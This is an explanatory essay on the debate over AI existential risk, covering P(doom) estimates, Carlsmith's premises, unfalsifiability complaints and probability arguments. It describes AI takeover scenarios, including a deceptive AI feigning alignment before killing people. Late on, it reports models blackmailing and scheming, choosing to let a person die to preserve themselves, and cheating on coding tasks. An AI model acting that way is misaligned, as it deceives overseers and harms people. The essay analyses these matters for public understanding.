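# Dismissal and engagement in the debate over AI catastrophe: unfalsifiable scenarios, refusal to argue, and testable claims

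## What are the two sides accusing each other of?

The debate over AI catastrophe is about whether artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Concerned people, whom opponents call "doomers", think this has a substantial probability of happening this century. Skeptics think the probability is very low, or that nobody can usefully estimate it. A person's estimate is called their P(doom), and estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, at effectively zero.

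The two sides are far apart, and each also thinks the other argues badly. A good part of what they write is about this. Skeptics complain that nothing could ever prove the feared scenarios wrong, while people worried about catastrophe complain that skeptics dismiss their argument without answering it.

### From a forum thread to the evening news

In February 2015 Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the skeptics their best-known line. He argued in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that working to keep AI from turning evil made as much sense as fighting overpopulation on Mars, which might be a pressing problem in some later century but which nobody could do anything productive about yet. By March readers of LessWrong, a forum where many of the concerned gathered, were examining the remark in a thread titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI"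 meant unfriendly AI). Ng repeated the line at a San Francisco conference a year later. Fortune (2016) also reported that he had no objection to a committee studying the danger, "but I don't want to be on it."

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought many more people into the debate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In May many of the best-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement, which Field quotes, placing "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war.

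In April 2025, a group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast with two endings, one of which has nearly everyone killed. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", which predicts that AI will spread slowly, as earlier inventions did. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Later that year, the startup Mechanize answered with an essay calling such stories unfalsifiable.

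By September 2026, AI catastrophe was a subject on American television. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, told Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Brown (2026), in the Scripps News report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, gave a national audience industry insiders' claim that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, recounts that leaders of AI companies called for slower development and that some people wanted laws and treaties to force it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, but complains of a smear campaign, apparently from the right, that painted Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence.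 Hugh Linehan (2026), in the Irish Times column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that newspaper coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

### Four claims that travel together

A headline like Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) suggests two teams. There are more than two, because the case for catastrophe is a chain of separate claims, and people get off at different links:

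1. **Capability.** People will build very capable AI, perhaps superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.
2. **Goals.** Such AI may have goals its makers did not intend. Preventing this is the problem of alignment, getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend.
3. **Takeover.** AI with unintended goals could take power from humans and keep it.
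4. **Extinction.** Humanity's loss of power could end in its death.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument in six premises, all set before 2070. The first is that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, makes plans, and accurately understands what power would bring. The second is that there are strong incentives to build it. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to make than systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless. The sixth is that this outcome is an existential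 catastrophe.

The usual explanation for why an AI with odd goals would seize power is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give self-preservation as the example, because a system that no longer exists cannot achieve its objective, whatever the objective is. More resources also help with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence connects the claim about goals to the claim about takeover, and someone who has never encountered it will find it bizarre that a badly specified objective could lead to the loss of the planet.

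Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones hold, then multiplies the estimates. Someone who gives each of the four claims above a 60% chance in this way arrives at about 13% for all four. A person can therefore consistently think each step more likely than not and still expect humanity to be fine. Carlsmith's own total was about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% by May 2022.

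Carlsmith's version also doesn't require anyone to die, only permanent disempowerment. *AI 2027* depicts people being killed off, other writers stop at loss of control, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyzes extinction separately. Swoboda and colleagues find that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and propose keeping "existential risk" for extinction. Until people agree on something like that, two of them can quote the same P(doom) while estimating the probability of different events.

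### Skeptics of what?

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the argument for AI catastrophe to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. The paper then groups the ways humanity might survive by which premise fails. Skeptics can be grouped the same way, by which premise they reject.

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the capability claim as the concerned usually put it. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extend from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. An intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and poor at others, and it still has to learn about the world by looking and experimenting. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks the argument doesn't require so strong a claim. In *An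 Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he argues that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3, some later model will be smarter than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass people. Ng's form of the denial, which put dangerous AI hundreds or thousands of years away, has held up less well than Pinker's. In 2015, Ng cited the poor quality of machine translation as part of his evidence, but an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

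Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute disputes the claim about goals. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. LeCun accepts that superintelligence will arrive but disputes that it will take over. He expects it to come gradually, with people developing countermeasures as they always have. In his account, everyone's personal AI assistant will block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and new techniques will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Marcus accepts that AI is already doing harm and that many of the risks are real, but he rejects the claim that everyone will be dead by 2030.

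Some people called skeptics don't dispute any of the four claims. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, object mainly that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms happening now. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats that talk as a story imposed by the AI industry, and LaBossiere suggests the industry may want to frighten governments into writing rules that rich companies can meet and new competitors cannot. That may be true, but companies can have selfish reasons for saying something true, so their motives don't determine whether the four claims are correct.

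There is some evidence that the debate has two sides. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions clustered into two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. But only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and correlations between beliefs could be as weak as 0.25, which leaves plenty of room for mixed views. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

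The two camps mostly agree about the present. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including LeCun and Yampolskiy, and find where optimists and pessimists contradict each other. On existential risk, about two thirds of the basic disagreements were over forecasts or over what causes what, while 19% were over current facts and 11% over values. One podcast's guests are an unusual sample, and software sorted the disagreements. Still, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether a bad failure would leave a second chance. If the dispute is mainly about forecasts, it matters a good deal whether those forecasts can be proved wrong.

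### "Nothing could ever prove you wrong"

Skeptics complain that some AI catastrophe scenarios are unfalsifiable. The clearest example is the darker ending of *AI 2027*, as retold in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). A superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. For most of that story, people see just what they would see if alignment had worked, so good behavior by AI cannot count against the scenario, while bad behavior counts in its favor. A skeptic may fairly ask what role evidence plays here, and what a probability based on such a story measures. Pinker calls such probabilities "moods with decimal points", a phrase the writer Hollis Robbins (2026) highlights in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*.

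This complaint draws on an idea from the philosopher Karl Popper. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. In *Science*, a lecture on telling science from its imitations, Popper (1957) made this the test of a scientific theory, saying that a good one "forbids certain things to happen". Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that starlight passing near the sun would bend. Astronomers could check this during the eclipse of 1919, and if the light had not bent, the theory would have been refuted. By contrast, the psychologist Alfred Adler could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save a child, so neither act could count against his theory. Popper also warned that people can cheat by patching a theory after each failed prediction so that they never have to give it up.

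Popper's test is milder than people sometimes suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he did not think unfalsifiable claims were meaningless or useless, and he allowed that they can become testable later. Copernicus's sun-centered universe could not be tested at first, but astronomers later worked out how to test it. Patching a theory is also acceptable if the patch yields a new prediction. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, then calculated where it must be and found Neptune.

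No observation could disprove the claim that "AI will someday destroy humanity", because it has no deadline. Carlsmith picked 2070 partly because many readers should live to see the claims "falsified or confirmed". Everyone's forecasts need to be testable, so a forecast that AI will turn out to be a normal technology must also rule out some outcomes.

### "You haven't answered the argument"

The concerned side's complaint is about remarks like Ng's about Mars. In a survey of objections, Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy quote the reply that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies are already spending enormous sums on more capable AI. On this view, a better comparison is a plan to send everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe. Ng did give a reason for his remark, which was that the danger was too distant to work on usefully, but people can keep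 repeating the remark after the danger has come closer.

Swoboda and colleagues set out to give the skeptics' case a fair hearing, but found that critics had made it mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and rarely in rigorous scholarly work. Field found that 63% of the experts surveyed had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", and that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be weaker evidence against the skeptics than it seems, because people who think a subject is empty don't read up on it, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether unfamiliarity caused the doubt or resulted from it. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew somewhat less than the other respondents about practical machine learning.

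Some people who warn of AI catastrophe also dismiss skeptics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) usefully distinguishes denialists, who think there is no danger, from skeptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. It then classifies the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which labels them as mistaken before explaining why.

Together, the two complaints help explain why some people would rather not argue at all. Their stance is captured by a line from the 1983 film *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play". In the film, a military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles comes close to starting a war. Its creator and a teenage hacker set it to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game ends in a draw. It then runs through all its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them, and gives up. The line is an awkward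 motto for refusing to discuss dangerous AI, because it comes from a film about a dangerous computer, and the computer reaches that conclusion only after playing every game to the end.

Few people follow the motto anyway. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander, angry at some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and set out his objections in writing. Alexander replied that he had wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence, not to find the truth. He then answered the objections one by one, and Pinker responded in November with an essay that takes most of an hour to read. Robbins, judging the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, points out that both men think AI is dangerous, want it regulated and do not want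 it banned.

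## Why do arguments over specific disaster scenarios go nowhere?

When people first hear that AI might kill everyone, they usually ask how. The question is fair, but the conversation that follows often annoys both sides without changing anyone's mind.

### How the exchange goes

Suppose the concerned person answers with something like the darker ending of *AI 2027*, where an AI releases biological weapons. The skeptic attacks the weakest detail, asking who does the lab work if the AI has no hands, how it tests a new germ without anyone noticing, or how the germ reaches people on remote islands. The concerned person can answer some of this but eventually gets stuck, and says that the germ was only an example and that a superintelligence would think of something better. The skeptic thinks the concerned person dropped the claim as soon as it was challenged, while the concerned person thinks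 the skeptic takes a flaw in one story to mean that everyone is safe. Then the concerned person tells a new story, perhaps about drones, or the skeptic demands to know something else, perhaps why an AI would want to kill anyone, and the argument repeats.

In the LessWrong thread *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, for example, Logan Zoellner put the chance of doom at 2–20%, which is low for that forum, and invited readers to argue for a higher number. Zoellner ignored long lists of claims because anyone can produce a hundred arguments for the opposite view. Zoellner considered short arguments, such as "powerful systems can do unpredictable things", weak and counted all of them together as one bit of evidence. (One bit doubles the odds, which raises an estimate of 13% to about 23%, not to 30% as Zoellner thought.) A good argument had to fit into a sentence or two, and every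 claim in it had to be self-evident or backed by evidence.

That standard is hard to meet. One commenter replied that a useful estimate requires specifics, such as what kind of AI people build, who controls it and how they try to keep it safe. Another pointed out that an argument's length depends on how much the speaker and listener already agree on. Zoellner wanted brevity because a longer chain of reasoning has more steps that could be wrong. But a concerned person who leaves out details to avoid writing a list ends up with a weak argument.

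The same moves appeared in the comments. Someone compared the debate to arguing, before anyone had invented the engine, about whether a person could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. Another reader objected that speedboat companies have good reasons not to kill their customers. The first commenter answered that the analogy wasn't perfect and that the point was that details matter. Elsewhere, a skeptic granted that an AI would have plenty of ways to kill people but said the argument was weak on motive. Someone replied with catastrophes in which the AI needs no motive, such as a person using AI to create a virus, or an AI arms race that leads to a world war. Those dangers may well be real, but the dispute is about an AI taking power for itself.

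Arguments over specific disaster scenarios stall because the skeptic keeps asking for more detail, and every added detail makes the story less likely. The concerned person keeps retreating to less detailed versions, which are more likely to be true but harder to check. Mechanize's essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never cleanly lay out their premises, which makes a reply hard to write. The vaguest version of the scenario is that AI might somehow do something terrible. Nobody can refute that, and a skeptic may call it Pascal's mugging, a demand for action that rests on a tiny probability multiplied by enormous stakes.

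### Six steps and ten routes

A simple rule of probability explains why each side finds its own position obvious. An AI that kills people with a germ made by a mail-order laboratory is one kind of AI that kills people with a germ, so the longer description can't be more probable than the shorter one. The longer description often feels more probable because its details make it vivid, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

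If a disaster scenario requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% per step, it is about 1.6%. So a skeptic gains a lot by getting a concerned person to commit to six specific steps.

But catastrophe might arrive by some other route. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is again about 26%. A skeptic who rules out one route entirely lowers the total only to 24%. This is why concerned people seem unbothered when a skeptic refutes one of their examples.

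However, the ten routes may not be independent. Perhaps they all require an AI that wants to take power from humans, and perhaps there is only a 10% chance that anyone builds one. Then the total cannot exceed 10%. If each route still has a 3% chance overall, it must have a 30% chance once that AI exists, and the total for all ten comes to 9.7%, so another twenty routes would add almost nothing. In that case, both sides should argue mostly about whether AI will want power rather than about laboratories.

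Skeptics can also reply that humanity has many defenses. Suppose a takeover plan must get past five obstacles, each of which stops it half the time. The plan then has about a 3% chance of success. If ten such plans face entirely different obstacles, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%. But if they all face the same five, and whatever stops one plan stops the rest, the chance stays at 3%. Real plans would share quite a few obstacles. Under any plan, an AI needs electricity and computers, and for some time it would probably need human workers.

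Failed attempts would also change the odds for later ones. Carlsmith thinks people might contain a series of worsening AI failures, and that each could prompt recalls, new laws or even international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But these responses depend on people seeing the early failures, and an AI with long-term goals might wait for a better chance, like the one in *AI 2027*, leaving people with no practice at containing such failures.

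### Carlsmith's numbers

Carlsmith's six-premise argument avoids much of this trouble because it lists steps that most routes to an AI takeover would share, without depending on any particular weapon or plan. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, how likely the same premises were. Carlsmith gives their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Each probability again assumes that the earlier premises are true.

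| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's report, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| AI seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
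| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were gloomier than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought dangerous AI was more likely to be possible and harder to make safe, but they were much more confident that people would stop it before it did irreversible harm. Carlsmith also saw a big gap between a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control. The two columns differ on the last premise too, but Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics. Nobody would have found these disagreements by arguing about germs, and finding them may be the best reason to split a claim into stages.

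The totals deserve less trust. When Carlsmith tried low and high guesses for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. The total is also a lower bound, because an AI could take over without all six premises being true. For example, someone with no strong incentive to build a dangerous system might build one out of scientific curiosity.

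### Does splitting a claim into stages drive its probability down?

Yudkowsky thinks the whole method of multiplying probabilities across stages is unsound and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the standard example, a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, for a total of no more than 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

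Arbital accepts that a low estimate in August may have been reasonable, and says the mistake was in the later stages. A candidate who has survived four hard tests is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should raise the estimated chance of passing the fifth. People struggle to imagine being that surprised. They also avoid giving very high probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the total, and a skeptic with a motive can always think of another stage. Some stages may also be unnecessary. Trump collected so many delegates that Silver's last stage, a fight at the convention, never happened.

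These are good warnings, but the multiplication is correct. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticizes a blogger who reached a low estimate by multiplying the probabilities of five stages, and points out that even five stages at 90% each give only 59%. If catastrophe requires five things and each has a 90% chance given the others, 59% is the right answer. To refute the blogger, a critic has to show that a stage is unnecessary or that one of the numbers is too low.

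It is also unclear whether estimating in stages usually fails. Jeff Kaufman, whose own staged estimate was one of Yudkowsky's two examples of failure, notes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that businesses estimate this way all the time. To predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, they estimate how many will get through each step, which works much better than guessing the final number. But businesses have data on each step, which nobody has for AI takeovers.

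Carlsmith knew about the objection and tried to test for it by reducing the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. That also gives about 5%, but Carlsmith admits to being used to thinking in terms of the original six, so the test doesn't prove much. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith added that refusing to split a claim can also be dangerous, because it can hide how many things the claim requires. The superforecasters' answers give Yudkowsky some support. Multiplying their median answers gives about 0.2%, and their own overall estimate was five times that. But the product of a group's medians doesn't have to match its overall estimate, so splitting the question into stages may not explain the whole gap.

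In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. People must solve the technical problem of alignment, the organization that builds the AI must handle it well, and somebody must have a plan to stop everyone else from destroying the world. If each of three such requirements had a 50% chance of being met, humanity would have a 12.5% chance of survival. Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly argues that people should estimate the chance of reaching a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, because avoiding one disaster doesn't prevent the next.

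So either outcome looks unlikely when a writer describes it as a chain of requirements. The chances of catastrophe and survival must still add up to 100%, so people can check their estimates. Anyone who gets 5% for catastrophe using Carlsmith's stages and 12.5% for survival using Soares's has made a mistake somewhere, and ought to find it before quoting either number.

Counting routes to disaster has a matching flaw, which a writer called TFD describes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Small overestimates of each route's probability can add up to a large overestimate of the total. Ten independent routes give a total of about 10% if each has a 1% chance, 26% at 3% each, and 46% at 6% each. Few people can tell by intuition whether a strange event has a 1% chance or a 6% chance. TFD adds that people rarely do this calculation. Instead, they say that the case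 for doom is "disjunctive", meaning that there are many ways for it to happen, and let the listener imagine a large number.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Concerned people also refuse to defend a particular story because they think nobody can know how a superintelligence would defeat humans. They usually explain this with chess. The chess program Stockfish is far better than any human, so everyone can predict that it will beat a grandmaster, but nobody can predict which moves it will make, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does. They argue that people's failure to think of a convincing way for a superintelligence to defeat them is therefore no evidence about whether it would.

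Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, responded by questioning the analogy's assumptions. He asked why we should suppose that humans and AI are in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, and why all humans count as one player and all AIs as the other. He also asked whether the AI wants to win, or wants anything, and whether winning means ending up with more resources than people have or killing them all. Barnett thinks the argument looks much weaker once someone fills in these details.

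The chess analogy shows that someone can predict a result without predicting how it will come about, so a skeptic can't refute people who worry about AI catastrophe just by asking for the exact method. (Whether AI's endpoint is in fact easier to predict than the path to it is a separate dispute.) But people trust Stockfish to win because it plays by fixed rules, its programmers gave it the goal of winning, and it has repeatedly beaten strong players. It also starts with as many pieces as its opponent. With only a king and one pawn against a full set, it would lose to a decent amateur. Humans currently own the power plants, factories and armies, so people who use the analogy need to explain how an AI would gain comparable resources. They also need a separate argument that an AI would try to defeat humans, because the analogy assumes that it would.

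### A hundred arguments

When one argument for AI catastrophe is challenged, a concerned person can usually switch to another. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn criticized this habit in the essay "On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom". Gyges summarizes the essay in *Against Doom & Pause AI* as saying that people seem to believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because any particular argument convinced them, and that having many arguments is not a merit in itself.

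More arguments for AI catastrophe don't necessarily provide more evidence. A doctor who sees the same disease in a blood test, a scan and a biopsy is right to be more confident, because each test could have come back negative and they go wrong for different reasons. Ten arguments that all assume AI will single-mindedly pursue a goal are closer to ten photocopies of one blood test. How people collected the arguments also matters. A community that spends twenty years looking for reasons to worry will find plenty, even if the danger is small.

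The clearest warning sign is that a person's P(doom) never changes when their arguments fail. Someone who loses three of their ten arguments should be a bit less worried than before, and if they aren't, their worry didn't depend on those arguments. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* comes close to admitting this. Its author has thought about the problem since 2008, considers the arguments on both sides bad, and still believes that AI will probably kill or disempower everyone unless people specifically design it not to or never build it. This position is consistent, since people can argue badly for a true conclusion. But refuting their arguments won't change this author's mind, so a skeptic would do better to ask for the author's own reason.

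1a3orn's explanation of why people believe in doom doesn't show that they're wrong, because an idea can be both catchy and true. Skeptics collect arguments too, though Gyges, in listing the case against inevitable doom, tries to include only arguments that overlap little and whose failure would considerably strengthen the case for doom. Concerned people could do the same by saying which of their arguments matter most and how far their estimate of the risk would fall without each one.

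### Looking for gaps instead of holes in a story

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, found a better way to criticize the case for catastrophe than arguing over specific scenarios. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces the case to three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals; those goals will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe; and if most such systems have bad goals, the future will probably be bad, because they will be able to take control of it. Grace then looks for gaps in each step and, for most of the gaps, describes what the world might look like if that gap mattered.

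One gap concerns how thoroughly an AI would pursue its goal. Instrumental convergence is most dangerous in a system that always does whatever would best achieve its goal, but a system can push toward a goal without doing that. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees without acquiring resources to pay for better heating. Some AI between these extremes may be very useful and not very dangerous. Companies would have reason to prefer it, just as employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who serve the company in surprising ways. If this gap matters, Grace expects AI systems that work hard to make Walmart profitable, with strategies and business forecasts, but never try to manipulate everybody's brain with nanotechnology.

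Another gap is about how closely an AI's values must match human ones. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so an AI missing just one part of it, such as the dislike of boredom, might fill the future with repetitions of a single perfect moment. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose looks terrible, yet AI that learns from photographs almost never leaves it out. An AI that learns values from huge numbers of examples might similarly make small errors throughout but no disastrous ones. Grace mentions a serious exception, in which training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share human values. Its real goals could then be almost anything.

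A third gap is that the argument works only if the AI has long-term goals. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to save up for better chess training. Likewise, an AI whose goals end this afternoon has little reason to take over the world.

Grace doesn't claim that this shows people are safe, and says that some of the gaps can probably be filled. But the criticism is useful because each gap is in a step that nearly all the stories share. If AI systems turn out not to pursue goals relentlessly, the germ story and the drone story both become less likely, and a third story would usually have the same weakness. Grace also describes the observable signs of each gap, so people can watch for them. In one of these descriptions, from 2022, most customers want AI that turns inputs into outputs, like an image generator, and few want AI that tries to get things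 done in the world. Companies have since put enormous effort into agents that do try to get things done, so that reassurance is weaker than it was.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) similarly converts Carlsmith's premises into shorter claims, so researchers can look for evidence on each one separately.

### What a scenario is good for

Disaster stories are useful against a skeptic who says that AI could not possibly kill everyone, because one story that survives scrutiny proves the skeptic wrong. The skeptic is right to attack the details, since a story with a fatal flaw proves nothing, and the concerned person is right to fix the flaw and try again. The argument goes nowhere when one of them is talking about whether a catastrophe is possible and the other about whether it is likely.

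It is easy to show that a disaster is possible, though, and doing so doesn't require a specific story. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* argues that AI will probably change every aspect of life very quickly, and that fast change is hard to steer when powerful groups want different things, so the result could be very bad for people. The essay deliberately makes no claim about how likely this is, and its author finds talk of precise P(doom) distracting at best.

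A disaster scenario can also reveal a missing safeguard. If the plot depends on a laboratory that makes dangerous DNA for anyone who pays, somebody should find out whether real laboratories screen their orders, even if the AI in the story seems ridiculous. A human terrorist could place the same order.

People can't tell from a story how likely a catastrophe is. A good writer can make an unlikely future feel inevitable, whether it ends in disaster or everything turns out fine. To work out a probability, people would need to know about all the routes to catastrophe that nobody has written down, how much those routes have in common, and how often something would block them.

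This becomes a practical problem when safeguards conflict. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, recommends thinking about several scenarios at once, because a measure that helps in one can do harm in another. For example, fear of AI in the wrong hands is a reason to restrict powerful models to governments and trusted companies, while fear that a few people will use AI to seize power is a reason to spread it widely and make its use more transparent. The post favors neither extreme. Choosing a point in between requires some idea of which danger is more likely, which a well-told story about either one doesn't provide.

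## Is the case for AI catastrophe unfalsifiable?

If a story can't show how likely an AI catastrophe is, people have to look for evidence instead. Some skeptics think evidence won't help either, because people who worry about catastrophe have stated their view so that no evidence could count against it.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) brought this complaint to a wide audience in Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World*. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that we were getting into a danger zone. The main answer he reported hearing was "You can't prove it won't happen!", and he took this as a reason to question the motives of people who worry about AI. His own motives can be questioned too, since TIME noted that his firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, but his questions about the hypothesis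 are good ones regardless of his motives.

Matthew Barnett asked a sharper version of this question in May 2024, in the LessWrong thread on the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published the strategy that month. MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, while Barnett put it below 20%. He argued that anyone whose understanding of AI justifies that much confidence should also be able to make new predictions about what happens before the disaster, and that MIRI rarely did.

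Eighteen months later, Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu turned the complaint into an essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and the essay begins, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." They have an obvious financial interest in the critics being wrong, but their essay gives the most complete version of the argument.

### The Mechanize essay

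The essay is about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the founders' summary, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training methods like today's will produce AI with preferences very different from human ones, and that once such AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They argue that nobody can predict what an AI will want by looking at what its makers rewarded, just as it would have been hard to predict that natural selection would produce humans who enjoy ice cream or peacocks with enormous tails.

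Because this is a claim about existing training methods, the founders looked for evidence from existing AI. In the chapter with the main argument, they found an 800-word conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company training an imaginary AI called Mink. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, and call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask the two to produce a hostile superintelligence.

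The book's online appendix lists some evidence. Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, blackmailed and schemed. In a scenario Anthropic invented, several models chose to let a person die to save themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became absurdly flattering after an update. Chatbots also drove some users into delusion, psychosis or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. The founders reply that nothing on the list is alien, since Hitler was human and humans also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They think the list fits a theory of human drives better, and add that most chatbots rarely do any of this.

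Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its real goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly and many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly. The founders respond by comparing the chatbot to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, from generosity to a plan to poison everyone, but they argue that the poisoning theory is implausible without some specific sign of poison.

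The cookie example works because everyone has met many coworkers and almost none of them were poisoners. People have similar experience with today's chatbots, so it makes sense to trust these chatbots with ordinary tasks. But nobody has experience with superintelligence. The two sides disagree about whether the good record of weak AI is good evidence about strong AI, and the cookie example doesn't resolve that disagreement.

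The founders' best technical point is that training an AI is more like learning than like evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which hold little information compared with its brain and none of what it learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. And learning often works as intended. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay point by point, replies that this fails for sex outside marriage, which many cultures have condemned and people have anyway. Both examples seem right, since upbringing is much better at shaping opinions than at removing appetites. The open question is whether an AI's goals will be more like opinions or appetites.

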